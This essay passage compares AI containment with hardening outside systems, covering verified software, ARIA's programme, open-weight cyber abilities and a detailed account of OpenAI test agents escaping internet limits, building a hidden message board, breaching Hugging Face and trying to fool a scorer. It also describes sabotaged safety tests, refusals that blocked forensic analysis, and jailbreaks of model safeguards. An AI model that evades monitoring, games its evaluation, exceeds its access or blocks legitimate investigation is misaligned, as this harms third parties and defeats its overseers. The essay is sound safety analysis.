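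This evidence is impressive but limited. Most of the published accounts come from people who ran the programme or built its software, although the attackers were independent professionals. DARPA ruled out attacks on the hardware and attacks that needed physical access to the quadcopter, and no proof about software can prevent radio jamming. The helicopter's flight computer kept an unverified commercial operating system, on the argument that an attacker could reach it only through the mission computer. The reasoning connecting the individual proofs to the security of the whole aircraft was informal. In its final report, the red team found the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack" and found no memory errors or breaches of separation in the verified components it assessed.

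The attackers were also human, and they had a few weeks at a time. An AI that can search for flaws around the clock would be a tougher opponent. But if the assumptions behind the seL4 proof hold, the verified code has no buffer overflows for the AI to find, however long it looks, so it would have to attack the assumptions instead.

### What a proof costs

seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and proving it correct took about 480,000 lines of proof, or 48 for every line of code. Fisher and colleagues report that the team spent two person-years on designing and writing the kernel, 11 on the proof and another nine on improving the tools. They give similar figures for other verified software:

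| System | Code and proof | Effort, in person-years | Speed compared with unverified software |
|---|---|---|---|
| **seL4**, a microkernel | 10,000 lines of code, 480,000 of proof | 13, without the tools | Sending a message takes about 10% longer |
| **CompCert**, a compiler | 42,000 lines together | 3 | Programs run 7% to 12% slower at usual settings |
| **CertiKOS**, which runs virtual machines | 2,000 lines of code, 18,500 of proof | 1 | Less than twice as slow on most tests |
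| **FSCQ**, a file system | 24,000 lines together | Under 5 | 80% of the speed |
| **Quark**, a web browser | 5,500 lines together | 0.5 | 24% slower |

Other estimates differ. ARIA estimates that seL4 took about 27 person-years and CompCert six. Trustworthy Systems gives about 25 for seL4, and thinks a second attempt would take fewer than ten because the tools now exist. It also says that certifying seL4 in the ordinary way for very secure software, at around $1,000 a line, would have cost $8.7 million and given less assurance. So a proof can be good value for a small kernel on which everything else depends.

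The seL4 proof doesn't show that anyone can prove a whole desktop operating system correct. At 11 person-years for every 10,000 lines, ten million lines would take 11,000 person-years. The real figure is probably higher, because effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's size, as Heiser (2026), one of seL4's developers, explains. A specification of size 10 would take 10², or 100, units of effort. Splitting the program into five independent modules of size 2 would reduce this to 5 × 2², or 20 units. Heiser calls this very optimistic, because the modules' specifications will almost certainly add up to more than the original one. A microkernel is also hard to split up, because its functions depend on each other.

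AI may change these figures by taking over the search for proofs, which is the most laborious part. ARIA cites a benchmark of 12,504 specifications for which language models had to write both a program and its proof. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language with a lot of automatic help, 44% in a verified version of Rust, and 27% in Lean, a general-purpose proof language. The benchmark dates from 2025, so current models would probably do considerably better. But the models started with finished specifications, and for seL4, writing down what counts as correct behaviour was a large part of the difficulty.

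### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aims to find out how far AI can push this. Its original plan was closer to containment. Programme director Nora Ammann writes in the programme's updated thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that the aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work behind a "gatekeeper" that enforced mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only in that way. It set aside £18 million for a non-profit to develop the machine learning.

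David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained why ARIA had dropped that part of the plan in an interview it published on 28 November 2025, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*. Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected. A dedicated team would therefore have been developing abilities that general models were likely to acquire soon anyway, and Dalrymple thought ARIA would probably have chosen none of the applicants. The £18 million went to tools for writing and checking proofs instead. ARIA later cancelled a planned call for work on physical systems, such as energy networks, and made cybersecurity the first application.

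Another reason Ammann gives for the change is that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time, so the programme would work on making society more resilient. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page adds that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The programme, which set out to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers, has therefore moved much of its effort to hardening the world outside, partly because its leaders no longer expect everyone to use gatekeepers.

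Dalrymple's favourite candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to communicate over dedicated wires, and many of those connections now run over the internet. A firewall at each end controls which messages get through. If someone proved that it passes only authorised messages, the old equipment behind it wouldn't need to be changed to protect it from attacks over that connection.

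The firewall was only a "leading hypothesis", and it is not one of the six example projects in the £20 million cybersecurity call that ARIA opened in May 2026. ARIA does ask for the same general kind of verified component, one that operators can add at the edge of an infrastructure network without redesigning the rest. One example is a system that decides which devices on a private network may find and contact each other. Another is a verified replacement for the software administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Two of the examples would contain AI agents by controlling their outputs or permissions, so the programme still includes some containment.

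ARIA plans to fund three to six "blue teams" to build such components, with roughly £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and one independent red team to attack them. In each eight-week cycle, a blue team builds and verifies something for six weeks, the red team attacks it for one week, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing a harder target. The teams must publish their specifications and proofs so that outsiders can check the claims. The red team has one week to attack, compared with six in HACMS, and must cover several projects at once, though it can study the designs while the blue teams are working. As of mid-November 2026, ARIA had not announced which teams it would fund, so there were no results yet.

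ARIA expects that, with enough proofs, defenders could gain the advantage in "pure cyber", meaning attacks that work only by sending data to a machine. It argues that such an attack needs the software to do something its designers did not intend, and a proof can show that it never will. Pure cyber excludes attacks that trick people, exploit badly configured systems or tamper with a product before it reaches the customer. ARIA estimates that pure cyber makes up 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so complete success would leave most of that cost in place, although defenders would have more time and money to deal with the other attacks.

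### Replacing software while it runs

None of this helps a water utility until someone installs it. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argue in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* that the main obstacle to secure computing is installation, much more than research. Engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s. For example, the idea of capabilities, which seL4 uses, goes back to a 1966 paper. These techniques would be adequate if society could rebuild all its computing on them. But software and equipment worth trillions of dollars already depend on insecure foundations, and a hospital cannot close while someone replaces its computer systems.

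Peterson and colleagues suggest a strategy they call "genetic takeover", a term from biology. A new system grows inside the old one and does not compete with it at first. It has to work alongside the old system and be useful while the old system still dominates. Once enough people use the new system, they can begin to move their work across, and eventually the old one becomes obsolete. Personal computers displaced mainframes in this way. Cities do something similar to prepare for earthquakes when they require owners to reinforce unsafe buildings during renovation, instead of demolishing them all.

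The helicopter is a small example of the same strategy. Engineers first moved Linux and all its programs onto seL4, then replaced the important parts. A DARPA programme called PROVERS is continuing this work. In 2025 Collins Aerospace reported that it had run its existing software for controlling groups of drones, unmodified, in a virtual machine on seL4, though so far only in a simulation that includes the real hardware. Collins has thus reached the first step of Boeing's process eight years after the helicopter's flight, which gives some idea of how slow adoption is even among military contractors.

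The mainframe comparison is also a little too encouraging. People bought personal computers because they wanted them, whereas the main benefit of a secure kernel is that it prevents certain bad things. The earthquake comparison is better, but building codes work because the law requires owners to follow them. Fisher and colleagues point out that society has traditionally not held software makers responsible for flaws, which leaves open who would pay. Expertise was also scarce. In 2006, the world had an estimated 5,000 or fewer specialists in formal methods.

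Peterson and colleagues doubt that a disaster would change this. After a major breach, they expect organisations to put even more effort into the methods they already use, because those count as best practice and nobody wants to experiment in an emergency. AI could weaken the barrier by making it much easier to rewrite old programs and prove things about them. It would help less where a new aircraft system has to be certified or a technician has to visit a pump controller. ARIA's preference for components that fit into existing systems is therefore sensible.

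### Defences beyond software

An AI could also do harm through biology, physical infrastructure or public opinion. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has proposed speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, without giving more power to a central authority. Buterin calls this *d/acc* (2025), short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, and divides the defences into four groups:

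- **Physical defence** keeps people supplied and safe when large systems fail. Solar panels and batteries, for instance, let a town keep some power if an attacker shuts down the grid.
- **Biological defence** includes clean indoor air, faster vaccines, and testing of wastewater to detect an outbreak early.
- **Cyber defence** covers the methods above, along with cryptography that lets people prove something about themselves without revealing anything else.
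- **Information defence** helps people judge what is true. Buterin's examples include prediction markets and Community Notes, a system through which users of a social network add context to misleading posts.

It is much easier to tell whether some of these groups work than others. A red team can test a helicopter's defences by trying to take it over, but there is no agreed specification for a healthy public debate. Biology lies somewhere in between. If each person with a new disease infects three others on average, measures that cut transmission by more than two thirds will make the outbreak shrink. Better ventilation helps cut transmission even if no one has identified the germ or knows whether it came from nature, a terrorist or an AI.

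Buterin considers timing the most compelling objection to this approach. Critics say that installing filters and rebuilding software would be a good plan if we had fifty years, but superintelligence may be only a few years away, so governments would also have to slow down dangerous AI. Buterin largely agrees, and discusses legal liability and a temporary cut in the world's computing power as ways to slow it.

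Screening of DNA orders is a biological defence that already operates on a large scale. Laboratories commonly buy long pieces of DNA from companies that make them to order. Before making the DNA, a company can check whether the customer is legitimate and whether the sequence resembles a gene from a dangerous virus or a gene for a toxin. These checks make it harder to turn a harmful design into a physical substance.

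Screening of gene-synthesis orders has gaps. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members agree to screen customers and sequences, has said that its members have about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. Some of the remaining companies may also screen, but they have not made the same commitment, and a malicious customer can look for one that doesn't.

Screening software can also miss dangerous orders. In *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening against Generative Protein Design Tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues, a team led by Microsoft researchers, used AI to redesign known dangerous proteins and tested whether four screening programs could detect them. The programs recognised the natural versions very well, but their results on the redesigned ones varied widely, and the weakest program missed most of them. After software updates, the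 programs caught on average about 97% of the redesigned versions that seemed most likely to work. The researchers did not make any of the proteins, so it is uncertain how many of those that got through would have been harmful. Companies also have reason to investigate the orders they catch, because a customer who is only turned away could try again with one of the 3% that the programs miss.

The update was a patch, much like Microsoft's. It closed a gap that researchers happened to look for, and better design tools may open another. Ventilation is less vulnerable to such tools, because a redesigned virus still has to travel through the air.

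## Which AI systems and which harms does each strategy reach?

A sandbox restrains only the AI inside it, and only while somebody keeps the AI there, whereas ventilation helps against a germ no matter who released it. The choice between the two strategies therefore depends partly on who has the AI and what harm it could do.

Five cases cover most of the AI systems people worry about. In the table, a misaligned AI is one with goals its developer did not intend. An obedient AI does what its user asks, which is dangerous if the user wants to cause harm.

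| AI system | Does containment apply? | Does world hardening apply? |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful developer's own misaligned AI** | Yes. The developer controls the servers and wants the barriers to hold | Yes, if the AI attacks something outside. It does nothing about harm inside the lab |
| **A careless developer's misaligned AI** | Only in principle. The developer could contain the AI but has skipped or loosened the barriers | Yes, and it may be the only barrier |
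| **Stolen weights** | Only before the theft. Afterwards the thief decides how the copy runs | Yes. A target's defences work the same way whoever holds the weights |
| **An open-weight model** | Only before release. Afterwards each user decides | Yes, for the same reason |
| **An obedient AI used by a criminal, a state or its own developer** | Partly. A company can monitor and ban a criminal customer, but a state or developer that runs the AI also controls its containment | Yes, unless the user already controls the target |

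Containment needs someone who is able and willing to maintain the barriers. A careless developer is able to maintain them, so a law could force it to do better, but a law can't recover weights that a thief has copied. The worst case for containment is a developer that misuses its own obedient AI. If a chief executive wanted to use the company's AI to gain power over a government, the staff who monitor the AI would work for the chief executive.

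A "yes" for hardening means that hardening can reach the attack, though the barrier may still fail. Hardening also does little for citizens whose own government uses an AI against them, because the government may already run the police and the power grid.

### The proliferation argument

In 2017 Peterson and colleagues argued that hardening is needed even if containment works perfectly, because a box protects the world only from the AI inside it. If the first AI to surpass humans at all intellectual tasks ran in a box with no way out, knowledge of how to build such an AI would still spread, and some people would build their own and release them. Those AIs would often be able to find flaws in the systems they encounter and invent ways to exploit them. The only limits on them would be the rules that other systems enforce, and a system can enforce its rules only if the software underneath is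 secure.

Their example of how such knowledge spreads is Stuxnet, one of the most sophisticated malicious programs of its time. Once people understood how it worked, attackers who could never have built it were able to reuse it.

A defence at the point of harm, such as the key switch on a pump controller, works against an attack from any source, including a company trying to seize power with its own AI. Containment and alignment lack this advantage because a careless or malicious person can leave them out.

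The argument's strength depends on how fast others can build a comparable AI. Knowledge of nuclear weapons has spread too, but few countries have them, partly because the materials are hard to get. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips, which might keep the strongest AIs in a few hands for years.

Peterson and colleagues also agree with Bostrom that a sudden jump to superintelligence is more likely than a gradual rise. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their case, because after a sudden jump, the first superintelligence might take over before anyone else had built one. Containing it would then matter more than anything that came later. They answer that people who could constrain such an AI should use that ability to spread the technology across many AIs, which would keep each other in check. But those people would first have to constrain it, which is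 what containment and alignment aim to do.

### Open-weight models in late 2026

In the 2017 argument, other people had to build their own AI, but companies now publish finished models. At the start of December 2026, the most capable open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI on 4 November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index of general ability, where Kimi scores 337 and the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scores 368. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was released on 1 December and scores 323. Kimi and Ergo are both a few months behind the best closed models.

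The gap is even smaller on some tasks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on a demanding test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

The best evidence on hacking concerns the GLM models from another Chinese company, Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, which came out in August, can build a complete cyberattack without human help. Anthropic, which published the analysis, competes with Z.ai and keeps its own best models closed, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, found something similar. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000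 of computing, after the fixes became public but before users received them. Such attacks are a problem for hardening by patching as well as for containment.

Other tests show the limits of these models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network and asked models to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the earlier GLM-5.2 stalled after about 11 steps, even though the network was undefended. But a full attempt cost about $46, so an attacker could afford many. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, scored 32.2% in a joint British and American test of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. When the institutes ran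 these tests in the summer, closed models still had the most dangerous hacking abilities.

A developer cannot contain an open-weight model after releasing it. The developer can no longer monitor how people use the model, ban a user, withdraw the model or make anyone install better safeguards. AISI describes these losses as permanent.

One safeguard that comes with a model's weights is its training to refuse harmful requests, but this safeguard is weak. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but none of ten tasks that involved developing an attack. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) adds that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did. In tests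 by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

A developer can also limit a model's hacking ability before release. Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the data and exercises it used to train K3.1 Pro, because it did not want to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these precautions, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Unlike containment, this limit remains after release, wherever the model runs. But it cut the score by only about a tenth, and K3.1 Pro still did better than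 its predecessor.

Recalling an open-weight model after its release would be hopeless. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that businesses across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models, and that much of this use is hard to track. Governments could still restrict future releases. China's commerce ministry has proposed that companies get approval before they share frontier models abroad, though open-source technologies would be approved automatically (Brand and Lambert, 2026, *Latest open artifacts (#25)*).

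Hardware partly limits who can run a model. Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly three trillion weights, which at one byte each take up about three terabytes, far more than the memory of a home computer. Most people who want to run the full model must therefore rent machines from cloud companies, which could check who their customers are and what they are doing. That would be a kind of containment run by the cloud company instead of the developer. It would not stop a state or a wealthy criminal group with its own machines.

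Open weights make containment nearly impossible, but they also help defenders harden their systems. A utility, for example, can run an open-weight model on its own computers to look for flaws in old software that no security company would bother to examine.

### Danger without a rogue AI

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks people pay too much attention to whether an AI might go rogue. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the basic danger is the power a superintelligence would give to whoever or whatever directs it.

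Deep knowledge of the world can be used for good or ill. Quantum mechanics led to modern electronics and helped lead to nuclear weapons. An AI that understands biology well enough to design cures will also understand a good deal about designing diseases. Its developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests, but militaries and some open-source groups will want models without such limits, and removing the limits is cheap. The biologist Kevin Esvelt spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to be far more helpful with pandemic agents.

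Access to AI's power will spread, and some people who get it will want to do terrible things. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training, and its leaders were trying to bring about the apocalypse. The cult killed dozens of people with chemical weapons, but its attacks mostly failed. Nielsen worries that AI would supply the competence such groups lack. If there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy way to kill most of humanity, AI could help people find it much sooner. Nick Bostrom calls the possibility that such recipes exist the vulnerable world hypothesis.

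Nielsen does not deny that an AI could go rogue, but argues that keeping control of it would not remove the danger. A superintelligence that is perfectly sandboxed and faithfully answers a general's questions could still design a catastrophic weapon. Nielsen also says that much work on alignment and control brings the danger closer by making AI easier to sell. Nielsen judges whether a piece of work is worth doing by asking whether it makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds defences and good government elsewhere. Hardening easily passes this test, while containment inside a lab often fails it.

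But the argument also counts against hardening. Nielsen points out that some attacks may have no defence, and that simple weapons can be very hard to defend against. If a recipe for ruin had no affordable defence, hardening would fail against it, and the best remaining option would be to give as few people as possible the means to find or make it. That would require containment, strict control of the necessary materials, or both.

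*Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, a January 2025 essay, rejects the vulnerable world hypothesis, arguing that the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea's modern arsenal might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state. A hostile superintelligence would be fatal if it were the only one, but it could be manageable as one among many if the defenders had more computing power. The defenders' AIs would probably also discover dangerous technologies first, which would give people time to prepare.

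The comparison with North Korea is less reassuring than it looks. North Korea's rulers want to survive, so other countries can deter them, but threatening the end of the world would not have deterred Aum's leaders. Even if defenders discover a danger first, they still have to act on it, which can be slow. In the essay's own example, researchers knew in 1996 that MD5, a widely used tool for checking data, had weaknesses, but many systems still used it in 2020.

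### Harms that need no break-in

Most hardening protects a target against an attacker who has to break in, but some of the worst things an AI could do involve no break-in.

An AI could sabotage research inside the lab. Say a company asks its AI to test whether the next model is safe, and the AI deliberately chooses tests that the model will pass. A secure power grid doesn't help, because the AI never leaves its sandbox or attacks anything outside, and the sandbox doesn't help because the harm is in the work the lab asked for. Only monitoring can catch it, for instance if people or a different AI repeat a sample of the tests. That job therefore falls to the lab, since the outside world might learn of the sabotage only after thousands of companies had come to rely on the faulty model.

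An AI could also misuse access that somebody has given it. If the water utility puts an AI in charge of its pumps, the gateway will let the AI's commands through, because the utility has approved them. Peterson and colleagues list six ways to get an agent, whether a person or a program, to act as someone wants:

- choose the agent carefully
- inspect how it works
- limit what it may do
- explain the request clearly
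- reward cooperation
- monitor the results

Computer security mostly deals with limits on what an agent can do. Limits alone don't stop an agent that benefits from misusing the powers its job requires, so Peterson and colleagues would combine all six approaches so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. Some hardening still helps against such an agent. For example, even an authorised AI can't deliver an overdose with a pump that is too small to deliver one.

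An AI can also get around technical barriers through persuasion. It could talk an engineer into raising the dose without exploiting any software flaw. The utility could require a second engineer to approve the change. If the AI had a 10% chance of convincing each engineer, and the two judged independently, it would have a 1% chance of convincing both. But if both relied on the same false report, that chance could be close to 10% again. Containment is not much better against persuasion, since even an oracle's answers can mislead people.

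People might also hand decisions over to AI slowly, through steps that are each legal, sensible and popular. Nielsen notes that people already leave financial decisions to trading programs, which contributed to a crash in 2010 in which markets lost more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes. Reversing such a transfer can be very hard. Nielsen compares it to switching off Facebook or X, which would be difficult even if people decided that the platforms were bad for society, because too many powerful interests depend on them. A lab's sandbox would not prevent the transfer, because the owners keep widening the AI's permissions on purpose. A utility's firewall would not help either, since there is no intruder. Preserving the ability to work without the AI would help, as the staff in Aliquippa could work without their control system.

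Unforeseen technology is hard to defend against because engineers can protect a system only against attacks they can at least roughly imagine. Experts can also be badly wrong about what is possible. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Some defences, such as clean air, are general enough to help anyway, but a superintelligence might attack with something other than a germ.

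Scientists occasionally foresee a danger. Some had been working towards mirror bacteria, organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones, but publicly gave up the work when they came to believe that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria. They had no vaccine or filter, so they chose not to create the bacteria, which is closer to containment than to hardening.

### Few holders or many

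People who would put containment first have to assume that only a few organisations will have dangerous AI, that all of them are willing to contain it, and that none of them is itself the threat. If three companies had an AI capable of shutting down a country's power grid, a government could send inspectors to all three. If 10,000 people had one, inspections would be pointless, because a single uncontained copy would be enough to shut down the grid. The government would do better to spend the money on protecting the grid.

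The case for putting hardening first doesn't depend on who holds the AI, but it does assume that someone can identify the targets attacks will pass through and that affordable defences will be in place before the attacks arrive. Those assumptions are plausible for hacking, where defenders know what they are protecting and have methods that work. They are much less plausible for persuasion or for a weapon that nobody has thought of.

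In late 2026, some dangerous AI capabilities are more widely available than others. Many people can already use AI for hacking, since anyone who can rent the hardware can run GLM-5.3. This makes hardening urgent whatever the labs do. A few companies hold the strongest models, and Raschka notes that they may also have more capable ones they have not released. Sabotage of AI research is mostly a danger inside those companies, where hardening the power grid cannot prevent it.

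## How does each strategy fail?

An AI can defeat either strategy even where the strategy applies. For example, it could escape from a lab despite containment or break into a water plant despite hardening. People would have different chances to notice and respond in each case.

| | Containment | World hardening |
|---|---|---|
| **How many barriers must break?** | Every barrier along one route out, in a single run | Every barrier at one target, and many catastrophes would take many targets |
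| **Is failure sudden or gradual?** | Usually sudden, though the owner may have loosened the barriers for months | Usually gradual, unless many targets share a flaw |
| **Who notices?** | The lab if its monitoring works, otherwise a victim | The target's owner, often because something stops working |
| **Can anyone reverse it?** | Only by reaching the AI before it copies itself somewhere unknown | Often, with backups and manual control, but not if people have died |
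| **Who is harmed?** | Potentially anyone the AI can reach | The target's owner and the people who depend on it |

Hardening tends to fail piece by piece, which gives the remaining defenders time to react. An agent's escape from the lab may harm nobody, because the agent still has to get past defenses such as a water utility's gateway. Breaking through that gateway lets it poison one town's water, but poisoning a hundred towns' water would take a hundred break-ins, unless they all use the same flawed controller. Before then, an operator will probably notice a strange reading and warn the others. For some harms, though, one failure is enough. A person who wants to start a pandemic needs only one DNA company that doesn't screen its orders, and after that the disease spreads by itself.

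An escape can be much harder to undo than a break-in, because repairing the sandbox doesn't stop a copy of the AI already running elsewhere.

The two strategies' failures also harm different people. A utility that neglects its controllers mostly endangers its own customers, while a failure of a lab's containment can harm people who had no say in how the lab ran the test and may never have heard of it.

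### Every run and every target

Containment has to hold on every run, so even a small chance of failure matters if a lab runs its agents often enough. If each run has a chance *p* of ending in an escape, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one escape in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 0.1% chance per run and 1,000 runs, that is about 63%. To bring that down to 1%, the lab would have to cut the chance per run to about 0.001%.

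Labs may run far more than 1,000 agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands in one set of experiments in July 2026. If each run had a 0.1% chance of escape, at least one escape would be practically certain in 10,000 independent runs.

A record of no escapes is weaker evidence of reliable containment than it seems. If each run had a 0.3% chance of an escape, a lab would still have about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 runs without one.

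Real runs are not independent, because they use the same sandbox and often the same model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the sandbox has a certain flaw, and that an agent finds the flaw, if it exists, in 1% of runs. The average chance of escape is still 0.1% per run, but the chance of at least one escape in 1,000 runs is now only about 10%. If the flaw exists, though, the lab should expect about ten escapes. These figures assume that the agents can't communicate. If they can, one agent's discovery may let hundreds of others escape.

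The same formula applies to targets. If an AI attacks 1,000 water plants and has a 0.1% chance of success at each, it has a 63% chance of getting into at least one. An attacker that can choose its target will do better. If 999 plants have good gateways and one still uses its factory password, the attacker can go straight to that one, so the high average standard doesn't stop it.

The attacker's goal determines how much the weakest target matters. An attacker who wants to frighten the public needs only one plant, but blacking out a whole country may require taking over many power stations, and every station that holds out reduces the damage. The only targets that must all hold are those where a single failure would be a disaster, and the suppliers they rely on.

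### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

Containment and an outside company's defences both failed in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got around restrictions on internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well an AI can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, though agents running the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model also took part.

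Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026):

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| **Late May** | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
| **27 June** | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
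| **5 July** | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut the service down |
| **7 July** | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| **11–13 July** | Agents break into Hugging Face's internal systems |
| **16 July** | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose AI was responsible |
| **17 July** | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
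| **19 July** | An alert leads OpenAI to agents that are attacking its own research systems |
| **20 July** | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| **21 July** | OpenAI admits its role publicly |

OpenAI had three chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Its monitoring tools raised alerts in June and July, but responders dealt with each problem separately. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand how important the agents' communication was. Their repairs happened to erase the board, but by 8 July the agents had built another one and were back on the internet.

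If the July responders had known what their colleagues saw in May, they would have had a good reason to keep the tests switched off. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

Hugging Face noticed much sooner, though it also had trouble connecting the signals. Its monitoring system uses language models to separate real warnings from routine noise, and a combination of signals eventually exposed the intrusion. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the technology company noze, several security tools had produced signals during the attack, but the system did not raise their priority enough for anyone to recognize the whole attack. The security team cut the intruder's network access on Monday, 13 July.

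The two busiest days of the attack were therefore a Saturday and a Sunday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response. Carlsmith warned of the same kind of delay inside labs.

OpenAI learned almost by accident that its own agents were responsible. While investigating the attack on its research systems, it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already revoked them because its intruder had used them. This was about eight weeks after the first sighting in May.

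### The damage and what limited it

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They obtained credentials for internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, which seemed connected with ExploitGym and a related benchmark. Hugging Face found no changes to the public models and datasets that its users download, but it had to rebuild the affected machines and replace many credentials.

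OpenAI (2026) says that the agents also used four accounts on four services run by other companies during the attack, including one as a staging post. The agents also gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. There they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. An intruder with those credentials might be able to interfere with the tool meant to catch it. OpenAI now recommends independent controls for preventing, detecting and stopping an attack, so that one flaw cannot defeat them all.

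Hugging Face's quick response limited the damage. The agents also lacked skill or luck, and most of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed failed. But the damage was limited in large part because the agents were not trying to destroy anything. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, one of Hugging Face's investigators, who found that the agent had only simulated every destructive command it sent to the cloud service.

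The agents had also gained permission to change Hugging Face's source code, but a review found no unauthorised changes. An attacker with the same access might have used it to plant malicious code in software that thousands of companies use.

Hugging Face first tried to use Anthropic's Opus and Fable models to analyse the records of the attack, but they refused much of the work. The records were full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, whose weak safeguards were an advantage for this work. It ran the model on its own servers, so the stolen credentials in the records did not have to leave the company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

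SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) points out that OpenAI had relaxed the same kind of safeguard for the agents that carried out the attack. It quotes Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, as saying that no leading AI company offers a verified way for legitimate investigators to get past these refusals. OpenAI gives trusted defenders more access through a programme, but it added Hugging Face only after the attack. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves, and to test it before they need it. It does not want AI companies to remove their safeguards.

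In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their own models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios.

### What people concluded from it

Commentators disagreed about whether the agents had "gone rogue". *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, who thinks they had not, because the AI was given a task and cheated at it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sees no sign that the model developed malicious goals of its own, but considers "rogue" a fair word for behaviour so far outside what OpenAI intended.

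The best evidence on this comes from Wijk and colleagues, two of whom work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and reasoned. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked and how to fool it, not to steal the test answers, as early reports said. Within hours of finding each other, they had worked out how to produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were worried about.

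Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, which shows how one discovery can turn into hundreds of failures. Most of the tasks they discussed were tasks no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some may have been impossible.

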